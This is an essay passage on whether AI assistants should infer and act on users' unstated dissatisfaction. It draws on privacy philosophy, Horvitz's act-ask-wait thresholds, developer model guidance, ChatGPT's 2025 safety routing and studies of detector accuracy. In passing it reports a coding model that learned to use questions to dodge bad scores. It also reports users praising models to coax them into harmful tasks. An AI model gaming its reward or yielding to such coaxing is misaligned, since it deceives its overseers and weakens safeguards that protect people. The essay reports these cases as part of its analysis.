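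Chat assistants are also too new to have settled norms, and a practice can become normal just because companies keep doing it. Nissenbaum's answer in *Privacy in Context* (2009) is to judge a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes and values of the setting. People go to an assistant for help, so a mood score that leads to better letters might well pass this test, while one that helps the company decide when to offer a subscription probably wouldn't. Contextual integrity therefore supports this view less reliably than it first appears to, because it can permit a good deal of inference.

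### Can an inference wrong someone?

In 2014 the charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up got an alert when somebody they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. Radar didn't tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because every tweet was public. Opponents started a petition within a couple of days, and the app was permanently withdrawn nine days after its launch.

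Rumbold and Wilson open with this case because philosophers in an influential tradition would side with the charity. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that someone who leaves a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right that they not look, even if she didn't mean to. Thomson doesn't discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson think her argument would also cover whatever a viewer infers from the picture. On that reasoning, a user who types a second request into a company's chat window would have no grounds to complain about what the company infers from it.

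Rumbold and Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right to privacy unintentionally. On their account, the right still covers information that a person did not know others could infer and would not have wanted public. Whether an assistant should act on unvoiced dissatisfaction would then depend on what the user knew. Most people realise that asking twice looks like dissatisfaction, but few realise that months of pauses and undone edits might show how they behave when they are hiding irritation. The account therefore protects users better against clever inferences than against obvious ones. It may also protect them less as they learn what software can do, although knowing that a company can infer something isn't the same as agreeing to it.

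Lauritz Aastrup Munch goes further, comparing the use of an X-ray device on somebody's private safe with the use of predictive technology to infer what is inside. He argues that if the two methods give about equally good evidence, there isn't necessarily any moral difference between them. Companies usually answer worries about inferring dissatisfaction by promising to make it more accurate, but on Munch's account accuracy is part of what makes an inference intrusive. A detector barely better than chance would be less intrusive, though it would still do harm by spreading false labels.

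Jakob Mainz takes the opposite side in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2024). He defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which someone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The principle agrees well with common sense. A detective who notices mud on a visitor's boots and concludes that he walked across the fields has only thought about what he saw, and it is hard to say what he has taken from the visitor. Similarly, someone who infers what is in a safe uses evidence they already had and, unlike someone who X-rays it, makes no use of the owner's safe.

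But one can accept Mainz's principle and still object to most of the uses that companies have in mind. The principle concerns only the right to privacy, so it doesn't settle whether a company may store the conclusion, sell it or train a model on it. It also applies only to information that was obtained legitimately, and whether it was may depend on what the company told users their messages were for.

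Munch has since defended an "inquiry account" of the right to privacy, which focuses on inquiring into someone. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* argues that the account must be rejected, and that people's judgements about particular cases reveal little about the nature of privacy. If philosophers are this divided about whether inference can violate privacy at all, the case against acting on what users leave unsaid should not depend on the claim that it can.

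### Whose word counts

Another argument, which doesn't depend on a right to privacy, is that what a person says she wants should outrank an observer's reading of her. When a user says "Thanks, that's great" about a letter the assistant wrote, she may be deciding to accept it as well as giving her opinion of it. She may think the letter is mediocre but good enough. An observer who insists that she isn't really happy could be correct about her feelings and still not be entitled to reopen her decision.

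Part of the support comes from a passage in the economist Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977), reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Sen complains that economists give each person one ranking of the options and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually chooses. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks. A single satisfaction score, such as the one Lin and colleagues compute, can't represent all four for the phone-bill user. She has an interest in getting the charge removed, but an evening off might serve her welfare better. She may think she ought to write the letter herself, but she chose to close the window.

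Sen also argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) that economists exaggerate how hard it is to learn what people want by talking to them and underestimate how hard it is to learn it from their choices. Politeness can affect choices as well as words. In a later paper, he describes a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the basket but leaves it there out of good manners. Anyone who dismisses the user's thanks as politeness and trusts her behaviour instead has to assume that politeness doesn't also affect her behaviour.

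Hausman (2012) criticises the idea that a person's preferences are just the ranking her choices imply. As the phone-bill case showed, choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

One reply is that people often misreport what they want, because they are polite, as Nass and colleagues found, and because they get used to what they have. Sen himself emphasized adaptive preferences, in which people in bad circumstances may come to notice only what is good in their lives. A user who has never had a good answer from an assistant might sincerely call a poor one great. Sen's work therefore supports asking people, and being slow to overrule what they say because of what they did, but it doesn't support taking every expression of satisfaction at face value.

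A defender's best response is that people can have the right to decide something even when they judge it wrongly. A diner can be wrong about which dish he'd enjoy and still gets to order. This seems right for matters that are the user's to decide, such as how long the letter should be or whether to try again. It doesn't help with facts about the letter, which disputes the wrong charge whatever she says about it. But the assistant can find that mistake by checking the draft against her request, without guessing her mood, and can tell her about it. Companies could learn many of the things they hope to learn from unhappy users by inspecting the answers, though no inspection of the draft would show that she finds its tone embarrassing.

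### The good waiter

Suppose a diner says that everything is fine but leaves most of his fish. A good waiter notices, asks whether he can bring something else, and perhaps takes the fish off the bill. The waiter has inferred something the diner kept back and acted on it without permission, and people call this good service. Friends do the same when they notice that somebody has gone quiet. If premises 4 and 5 were true as written, the waiter would need the diner's agreement before drawing any conclusion from the plate, which is absurd.

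Part of the answer is that the waiter makes an offer the diner can decline without admitting anything, rather than announcing that the diner hated the fish. This leaves the diner's polite "fine" unchallenged. Nagel could approve of this, and an assistant could do something similar by offering a shorter version of the letter. Still, the waiter did use what the diner kept back, so the defender needs to say what makes the company's case different. One way to find out is to change the waiter example a little at a time.

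Suppose first that the waiter has a perfect memory. He remembers for years that this diner leaves fish uneaten, so he recommends the lamb. Regular customers tend to like that, but they would like it less if he told other restaurants, or kept a note that this man says "fine" when he is angry. Memory alone doesn't seem to be the problem, but it makes other problems last longer.

Now suppose the waiter works for a chain with ten million customers, whose waiters all do what he does. This doesn't seem to wrong any particular diner more. But the chain can learn things no single waiter could, such as which sorts of people will put up with cold food. And as more restaurants adopt the practice, a diner who dislikes nosy waiters will find it harder to eat somewhere else.

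The waiter's purpose makes a bigger difference. Suppose he watches the plates to find out who will pay full price for bad fish. He may serve only ten tables and forget everything by morning, and his conduct is still objectionable. Self-interest isn't what makes it so, since diners know perfectly well that an attentive waiter hopes for a tip. They object because he is using their politeness against them and they can't see it. (Whether hidden influence of this kind amounts to manipulation is a question for a later section.)

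The chance to correct the waiter matters about as much. When he offers another dish, the diner can say that he had a big lunch, which clears up the mistake in seconds. A user usually can't correct a label in her profile this way, because she never sees it.

Whether the observer set out to investigate also matters less than one might think. Goffman's hostess deliberately watched her guest eat, to test what he had told her, and she seems as harmless as the waiter who happened to notice. If she had been collecting evidence for the guest's employer, her watching would seem much less harmless.

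The hardest case for this view is a cook who changes a recipe after seeing forty plates of fish come back half full. The cook doesn't know who left the fish, makes no claim about any particular diner, and does what diners expect. A strict defender could object that the diners never agreed to this use of their leftovers, but that objection would stop any cook from learning from returned plates. It seems better to weaken premise 5, so that a company needs a user's agreement only when it uses what she kept back for a purpose she wouldn't expect, or draws a conclusion about her that she has no chance to correct.

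## The view that a system should guess, then ask

On a third view, an assistant may infer that a user is unhappy, as long as the inference leads only to a question or an offer, and the user's answer settles what the assistant does. A waiter does the same when he guesses that a diner dislikes the fish and offers to bring something else, but lets the diner decide. The company still learns something about its bad answers, and the user can correct the guess.

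An assistant that asked after every reply whether the user was dissatisfied would be very annoying, so it needs a way to decide when a guess is good enough to ask about. The usual method comes from a program for scheduling meetings.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presented the paper in 2026 as the foundational framework for software that acts without being told to.

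Horvitz chose between the three options by expected value: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. LookOut was guessing at what people wanted to do, not at whether they were annoyed, but the method carries over. Let p be the probability that the phone-bill user is dissatisfied with her letter, and suppose the outcomes have these (invented) values for her:

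| | She is dissatisfied | She is not |
|---|---|---|
| Act: rewrite the letter unasked | +10 | −8 |
| Ask: "Should I change anything?" | +6 | −3 |
| Do nothing | −4 | 0 |

Asking helps her less than acting when the guess is right, because she has to stop and reply. It also does less damage when the guess is wrong. The expected values are:

- Acting: 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8
- Asking: 6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3
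- Doing nothing: −4p

Asking beats doing nothing when 9p − 3 > −4p, which means p is above 3/13, or about 0.23. Acting beats asking when 18p − 8 > 9p − 3, which means p is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The assistant should ask when p is between those two figures. At p = 0.4, for example, asking is worth 0.6, acting −0.8 and doing nothing −1.6.

If the assistant couldn't ask, acting would be better than doing nothing whenever p was above 0.36. Asking therefore prevents some neglect when p is between 0.23 and 0.36, and some unwanted meddling when p is between 0.36 and 0.56.

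The band moves when mistakes cost more, but which way it moves depends on the mistake:

| Change to the values | Ask when p is between | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 and 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mistaken action costs 16, not 8 | 0.23 and 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ignoring real dissatisfaction costs 8, not 4 | 0.18 and 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Needless question costs 5, not 3 | 0.33 and 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Needless question costs 6, not 3 | Never | 0.36 |

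The last row is a problem for the view, because once the penalty for a needless question exceeds about 5.7, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should either act or leave her alone. "Guess, then ask" is therefore good advice only where questions bother the user little. Horvitz knew this, and much of the paper is about making questions less disruptive. If a LookOut user didn't answer a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if the program estimated that the user probably wanted help. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer emails, because Horvitz had timed how long people read before they turned to their calendars. The ideal was a "courteous butler" who notices when somebody is too busy to reply.

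The values also change from moment to moment. An interruption is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. It should require a lower one when they're in a hurry, because failing to help is worse then.

Two features of LookOut would suit a chat assistant well. Users could set the values or thresholds, so someone who hated questions would get fewer. They could also choose a mode in which LookOut only showed a small icon when it would otherwise have stepped in, and they could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. Similarly, an assistant that guessed a user was dissatisfied could show an unobtrusive "try a different version" button and say nothing.

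However, the result depends on the numbers entered. Horvitz meant the values to be values for the user, but a company could enter its own instead, giving a question a low value because it makes people close the app. The formula also leaves out the user's interest in keeping her annoyance to herself, unless somebody adds it. And p has to be roughly right, which the next section shows is hard to achieve.

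### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked for feedback when it predicted that a user was dissatisfied. The bot made small talk with paid online workers. After each message from a worker, a classifier used that message and the bot's previous remark to score the worker's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, the bot carried on, and the worker's message became an example for it to imitate. If the score was below 0.5, the bot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and kept the worker's answer as training data.

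People gave usable answers. In a random sample of 200, just over half were remarks the bot could have made word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Others were suggestions, instructions ("answer the question about having children!") or lists of options. Hancock and colleagues trained the bot to predict these answers as well as to chat, then tested how often it picked the right reply from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation got 30.3% right, and adding 60,000 answers to its question and 60,000 imitated messages raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as 60,000 messages from conversations that seemed to be going well, presumably because each answer addressed a mistake the bot had made.

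The team also compared having a bot ask when it is unsure what to say with having it ask when the other person's response suggests that it has already said something stupid. Asking after such a response worked far better, because a bot can be unsure for harmless reasons. For example, it may be choosing between "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross", which are both fine replies to a question about dinner.

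The study shows that asking can produce good training data, but it supports the middle view less than it seems to. The workers were paid to talk to the bot, which gave them a reason to answer that someone asking about a phone bill doesn't have. Much of the dissatisfaction the classifier detected was also close to explicit, such as "What are you talking about?" The person who explained the mistake didn't get a better reply, because once the bot had an answer, it erased its memory of the conversation and asked for a new topic. On the middle view, the user's answer should decide what happens to *her* request, but in this study it only improved later versions of the bot.

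Later researchers mostly kept the guess and dropped the question. Wang and colleagues trace their own method, DRIFT, back to Hancock and colleagues through a series of projects that also learn from stored conversations. Nobody goes back to the user at any point. This is cheaper, and it avoids interrupting anyone, but it also removes the one step at which a user could have said that the guess was wrong. (Questions can go wrong in training too. Cursor's coding model learned to use them to dodge bad scores, as a later section describes.)

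In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested pausing as a gentler alternative to asking a question. They studied ten videos of counselling sessions to see how listeners use silence, then built a chatbot that varied its timing to match. It answered requests for information at once, but paused for longer after someone expressed strong emotion, to give them room to go on. Fifty people discussed careers and relationships with either this bot or one with fixed timing. Those whose bot varied its timing found it more humanlike and smoother, and told it more about themselves.

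Pausing is an attractive response to a guess about a user's feelings because it doesn't tell the user what they feel, and they can ignore it. But the user doesn't know that the pause depends on a reading of their mood, so they can't correct that reading. The pause also led people to disclose more, and whether that is a benefit depends largely on who stores what they disclose.

### What developers tell their models

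OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both have moved some way towards the middle view.

OpenAI's Model Spec permits models to guess what users want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as the instructions they type. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user wants.

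The new version also limits what the model may do with a guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. That is close to "guess, then ask", although Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

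One part of the guidance doesn't fit this view so well. Mowshowitz summarises it as an instruction for the model to work what it knows about a user into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This is just good manners when the user has stated the fact herself, such as that she is vegetarian. But if the model silently uses something it has inferred, such as that she gets irritated by long answers and hides it, she never learns that there is anything to correct.

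Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude is a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask the model to attend to several things that users may not state:

- *Immediate desires*, which the model should read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.
- *Final goals*, the reasons behind a request. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.
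- *Background desiderata*, standards that a user might not think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same programming language.

The instruction about bugs works like the waiter's offer, since Claude shares what it noticed and the user decides. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They add that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

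In a March 2026 article on its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI also describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because they get something of value and not because they feel compelled to. In research on conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges well at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on them. An assistant that only removed every sign of dissatisfaction could therefore please its users while serving them badly.

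These documents mainly govern what a model does in a conversation. A model could follow them while its developer scored the same conversation for unspoken annoyance, stored the score and trained on it. Anyone who wants a company to guess and then ask has to apply that rule to the company's data pipeline as well as its model.

### When ChatGPT switched models

In September 2025, OpenAI acted on guesses about its users' emotions without asking them first. In August it had replaced GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer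 before it replies, whichever model the user had chosen.

Late that month, subscribers noticed that replies in their GPT-4o conversations changed when the subject became personal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that the company was testing a safety routing system that might pass messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. The system routed each message separately, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

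OpenAI had told the public in advance, in general terms, and it would tell any user who asked. Users complained that nobody told them in the chat when the switch happened. They had paid for access to a particular model and were getting another, and they had no way to turn the switching off. Some reported that harmless messages triggered it, and many resented the implication that they were too fragile for the model they had picked. Turley answered that routing resembled the existing practice of sending hard questions to a reasoning model, and that it was part of an effort to strengthen safeguards before a wider release. In October the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and he promised to relax the restrictions for adults.

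The recurring complaint is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. It can be justified. John Stuart Mill opposed most paternalism, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed seizing a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, one should warn him and let him choose. In a chat, there is usually time to warn the user. OpenAI could have shown a line such as "Another model may handle this better. Switch?"

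The best defence of OpenAI is that this was about distress, which differs from dissatisfaction in two relevant ways. Dissatisfaction is an opinion about an answer, and the user is the authority on it, but somebody in a crisis may be a poor judge of what would help and may refuse an offer they badly need. A mistake is also more serious when somebody is suicidal, because they could die, whereas a mistake about a letter wastes a few minutes.

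Horvitz's method shows how much this defence justifies. If the harm of ignoring a real case is set at 100 instead of 4 and the other values stay the same, asking beats doing nothing once p reaches about 0.03, so the system should respond to even faint signs. But acting still beats asking only above 0.56, because that comparison doesn't include the harm of doing nothing. High stakes are therefore a reason to ask much sooner, but they justify acting without asking only if a question would help a distressed person far less than the switch would. That may be true of someone in immediate danger, but it is hard to believe of everyone who writes about an emotional topic, and Turley's description covered them too. A woman planning her father's funeral, for example, may be calm and just want help with the seating.

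None of this gives companies a similar excuse for acting on inferred dissatisfaction. If a user hides her irritation with a letter and the assistant does nothing, she ends up with a mediocre letter.

### Four cases

If the assistant misread the request and put the wrong charge in the phone-bill letter, it can find the mistake by checking the draft, so it should correct the letter and tell the user. If the bill shows two similar charges, it should ask which one she means, which she can easily answer without admitting she is annoyed.

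Suppose a student is working on a proof with an assistant's help. She deletes three attempts, stops typing for minutes at a time and sends curt replies. A detector that labels her frustrated would probably be right. But she came to learn how to prove things, and giving her the proof would relieve her frustration by ending the exercise, so her frustration is a poor reason to step in. The assistant should wait, or offer a choice between a hint and more time. It might do more if she keeps repeating the same mistake, since that teaches her very little.

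**A user hiding annoyance at work.** An employee uses his employer's assistant, knowing that his manager may read the logs. The assistant keeps botching a spreadsheet the manager designed, but the employee keeps typing "great, thanks". If the assistant writes "You seem frustrated with this", it puts the irritation he was careful to hide into the logs. Even his denial would look bad. The assistant can still offer to lay out the figures differently, as any helpful colleague might, but it should not mention his mood, and the company should not store a guess about it. The values in the table are different for him because a question about his feelings could harm him far more than a bad spreadsheet.

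A user who tells an assistant, "Don't guess how I feel. Just do what I ask," has already answered the question it would ask under this view, so asking again would be obtuse. LookOut had a manual mode for such people, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. The assistant may still check its own work for errors and follow corrections such as "SHORTER", because neither involves guessing the user's mood. It may also respond if the user writes that they intend to hurt themselves, since they have said so in words.

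In the first three cases, it is better to ask about the task. "Which charge do you mean?" gets more useful information than "Are you happy with this?", without asking about the user's feelings.

### Does asking make things worse?

Asking questions still interrupts people, and polite users may still not answer frankly. Some people also leave a request vague on purpose because they would rather see the assistant's best guess than specify everything beforehand.

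The natural reply is that the assistant should ask rarely, at a pause in the work, and only when the answer would change what it does next. It also helps to offer a choice, as the waiter does, rather than ask for a verdict, and to let people set their own threshold, as Horvitz did. But people with a low tolerance for interruptions may be in the last row of the table, where the assistant should never ask, and defenders of this view should accept that.

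A deeper objection, in the spirit of Nagel's defence of reticence, is that asking a user whether she is dissatisfied reveals that the system has inferred she is. Asking does seem better for her than having the software act on its conclusion in secret, but that doesn't show that asking is better than leaving her alone.

Careful wording solves only part of the problem. "Would you like a shorter version?" sounds innocent the first time, but if the assistant offers one only when its detector classifies the user as annoyed, she will eventually notice, and the offer will then reveal as much as a blunt question would. The assistant could avoid this by making everybody the same offer, but then it would bother many contented people. An assistant that asks more selectively therefore bothers fewer people but reveals more with each question. A permanent button for a different version is probably the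 best compromise, since it interrupts nobody and reveals nothing, although it won't help novices who don't notice it.

Strict defenders of the second view will still object that the software has to interpret the user's behavior before it can ask her anything. This is true, and LookOut did so too: it watched what people did with each email and learned from it. The objection is weaker if the software discards its guess once it has asked the question. It is strong again if the user answers "No, it's fine" and the company records her as dissatisfied anyway, because her answer then has no effect.

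## How accurately dissatisfaction can be inferred

The case for acting on unvoiced dissatisfaction is much weaker if software usually misjudges it, and a system that guesses and then asks the user also needs its guesses to be roughly right. Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because researchers test detectors against labels from different sources. Some ask users how they felt. Others ask people who read the conversation afterwards, and a detector that agrees with these readers may have learned only how dissatisfaction looks to an outsider.

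### Search, news and voice assistants

Search engineers faced this problem early, when they had to tell good abandonment from failure without knowing what searchers thought.

Short dwell time is just as ambiguous. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020) covers two weeks of reading by about 12,000 users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app. Readers left 28% of the articles they opened within five seconds. But the median time on an article was about 8 seconds in the group that mostly read about idols and models, and about 27 seconds in the group that mostly read about politics. Someone who opens an article for a photograph can be finished with it quickly. When the researchers removed the short visits and grouped readers by interest again, 31% of readers landed in a different group, which suggests that the short visits held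 information about what people liked. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they were satisfied, however, so the study doesn't show how often a quick exit meant displeasure.

In a 2016 Microsoft user study of voice assistants, Kiseleva and colleagues measured satisfaction and predicted it with 71% accuracy from clicks and queries, and with 81% accuracy after adding signals from voice, touch and reading. These figures mean little without the base rate, which is the share of users who were dissatisfied. If that share is 30%, a program that labels every user satisfied is right 70% of the time but never finds a dissatisfied one.

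### When users supply the labels

Saito and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 824 English chat messages from 107 conversations. They counted 147 of the messages (17.8%) as dissatisfied because each followed a ChatGPT reply that the user had marked as disappointing.

They compared several kinds of detector. They trained BERT-small, a small language model, on part of the data, but gave the far larger GPT-5.1 only instructions and at most two examples. They also tried outlier detectors, which turn messages into lists of numbers and pick out the ones unusually far from the rest.

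The researchers evaluated each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of messages from dissatisfied users that it flags. A detector gives every message a score and flags those above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more dissatisfied users but usually adds false alarms, so precision tends to fall as recall rises. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible cutoff, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random flagging scores 17.8%, the share of messages that come from dissatisfied users.

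| What the detector received | BERT-small | GPT-5.1, no examples | Best outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 22.7% |
| The reply and the next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 28.6% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best detectors clearly beat chance, but on average only about 33% of their flags would be correct. GPT-5.1 reached about 26%, even with two examples.

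BERT-small inferred dissatisfaction almost as well from ChatGPT's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it. If that holds in larger datasets, a company could find many of its disappointing answers without analysing how users responded. However, GPT-5.1 did benefit from the user's message, and BERT-small's scores may be inflated because messages from the same conversation could appear in both its training and test data.

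GPT-5.1 was worse at inferring dissatisfaction when it was given the assistant's reply as well as the user's message, seemingly in part because it mistook changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In one conversation, ChatGPT explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)", that had little to do with the explanation. The model labelled the user dissatisfied, but the user had only moved on. The mistake is understandable because Kim and colleagues had found that dissatisfied users often change the subject, though satisfied users also do so once they have what they need.

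Saito and colleagues also had to drop 50 of their original 157 English conversations because the user left right after the disappointing reply. Their scores therefore apply only to users who continued the conversation.

Satisfaction estimates have been more accurate in customer support. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 read 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm and score each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only 537 customers, about 6%, had given a rating themselves. In the 385 conversations where the researchers could compare overall scores directly, the correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and the customers' was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is high enough to be useful, but GPT-4.1 was off by two points or more in 83 of those conversations, about one in five. Excluding these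 raises the correlation to 0.91, though the researchers acknowledge that they could identify them only because they had the customers' ratings.

They also report an average satisfaction of 2.91 across all conversations, against 3.62 where customers gave a rating, and conclude that the silent customers were less happy. This is what defenders of acting on silence would expect. However, part of the gap may come from GPT-4.1, which sometimes makes people out to be unhappier than they are. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, used it to predict how about 10,000 baseball fans had rated a day at the ballpark, from 0 to 10, using only their written comments. With a basic prompt it came within one point 67% of the time, but where the comments mentioned problems such as long queues, that fell to a little over 40%. In earlier work on the same surveys, 86% of the large errors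 were too low. Plenty of fans complained about the parking and still had a wonderful afternoon. (All of these researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores.)

### When users write what they think

Detection is much easier when people put their reaction into words. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that judged whether a user was satisfied with a chatbot's reply. With satisfied and dissatisfied cases counting equally, it was right about 75% of the time when given only the conversation up to that reply, and about 95% when also given the user's next message. But those users had to write feedback whenever a reply was bad. For ordinary users, who could say nothing, the paper reports a much smaller gain, from 64.8 to 71.2 on a 100-point score that combines precision and recall. The researchers hadn't trained the classifier on that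 second set of data, which may explain some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in public logs of real conversations. They read every user message after the first in 109 conversations and marked whether it contained feedback. When two of them labelled the same conversations, they agreed fairly well. Very little of the feedback was praise. They then had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, label the messages. Judged against their own labels, 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 35.9% of all the feedback. Feedback was so common in these conversations that flagging messages at random would have been right almost as often.

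The praise was also a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. Users tended to praise the model when it answered something it should have refused, and some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. A system that learned to repeat praised responses would therefore be learning partly from people trying to get around its safeguards.

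When the team trained a model on answers rewritten in light of users' complaints, the model improved on a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. A strong model also wrote two new versions of each disappointing answer, one after reading the complaint and one from the original request alone. An automatic judge that saw the complaint rated the two about equally good, but a judge that saw only the original request preferred the version written without the complaint 81% of the time. This may help explain the mixed results, since what a dissatisfied user wants may be specific to that user and unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone.

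### When onlookers supply the labels

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers use up to July 2025, includes the largest known attempt to infer satisfaction from chats. The researchers had GPT-5 classify messages from a representative sample of conversations. The satisfaction classifier labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown based on what the user wrote next (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*).

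Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* compared its classifier of interaction quality with the ratings of people who read 149 public conversations. Those people hardly agreed with each other about quality, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa for the topic of a conversation was 0.46. The paper attributed the classifier's weak agreement with human ratings to "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone", as quoted in Gooding and Grefenstette's *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025). Such a classifier might still show a broad trend across millions of messages, but it would be a poor basis for a note in an individual user's profile.

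More recent work finds similar disagreement. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read 175 pairs of dialogues and chose which dialogue the user would find more satisfying, or said the two were about the same. The annotators agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19.

In some settings, people can agree much more closely than this, and models can match them. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators independently rated customer satisfaction in 150 conversations in which an AI agent handled customer-service tasks. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85, and the ratings of two recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. But a language model played the customers, so the ratings could not be checked against real customers' satisfaction. The agent had also failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that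 the annotators rated as satisfied, about the same failure rate as in the whole set. The annotators and models could evidently agree on how satisfied a customer seemed even though their ratings did not reflect whether the agent had completed the task.

### The shape of a conversation

Gooding and Grefenstette, at Google DeepMind, tried to predict satisfaction without directly using the conversation's words. Their method, TRACE, converts each message into a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together, so that a conversation becomes a path. It then measures the path: how much the assistant repeats itself, how far apart in meaning the user's successive messages are, how long the pauses are, and whether the conversation drifts from the user's goal.

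In about 2,100 conversations, participants recruited through a crowdsourcing service rated their own satisfaction on a five-point scale. The researchers formed 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings and tried to predict which conversation in each pair had the higher rating, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They tested the model on each of 76 users after training it on the others, so it never had ratings from the person it was tested on.

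| What the model used | Average accuracy | Spread between users (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and timing | 68.2% | 16.1 points |
| Full text | 70.0% | 20.1 points |
| Both | 80.2% | 17.1 points |

The ten-point gain from combining them is impressive and supports the idea that the rhythm of a conversation reveals something about people that their words don't. However, the comparison slightly favors the shape-and-timing model, because the researchers trained it on participants' ratings but only refined the instructions for the language model that read the transcripts. Choosing the better of two conversations is also easier than deciding whether one user is unhappy, since it needs no cutoff and ties are ruled out.

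TRACE gives another reason to be careful about inferring dissatisfaction from a change of topic. On average, users whose messages strayed further from the assistant's last reply were more satisfied. More intuitively, ratings were lower when the assistant repeated itself, and lowest when a user kept making consistent requests while the replies became less relevant.

Gooding and Grefenstette call the method "inherently privacy-preserving" because the final model uses measurements of the path and no text. But to calculate those measurements, software has to process the full transcript, the time of every message and, for some measurements, the participant's typed description of their goal. The method could still help protect privacy if a company deleted the text straight after calculating the measurements, because analysts would have less to read or leak. However, the most accurate version needs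 the full text.

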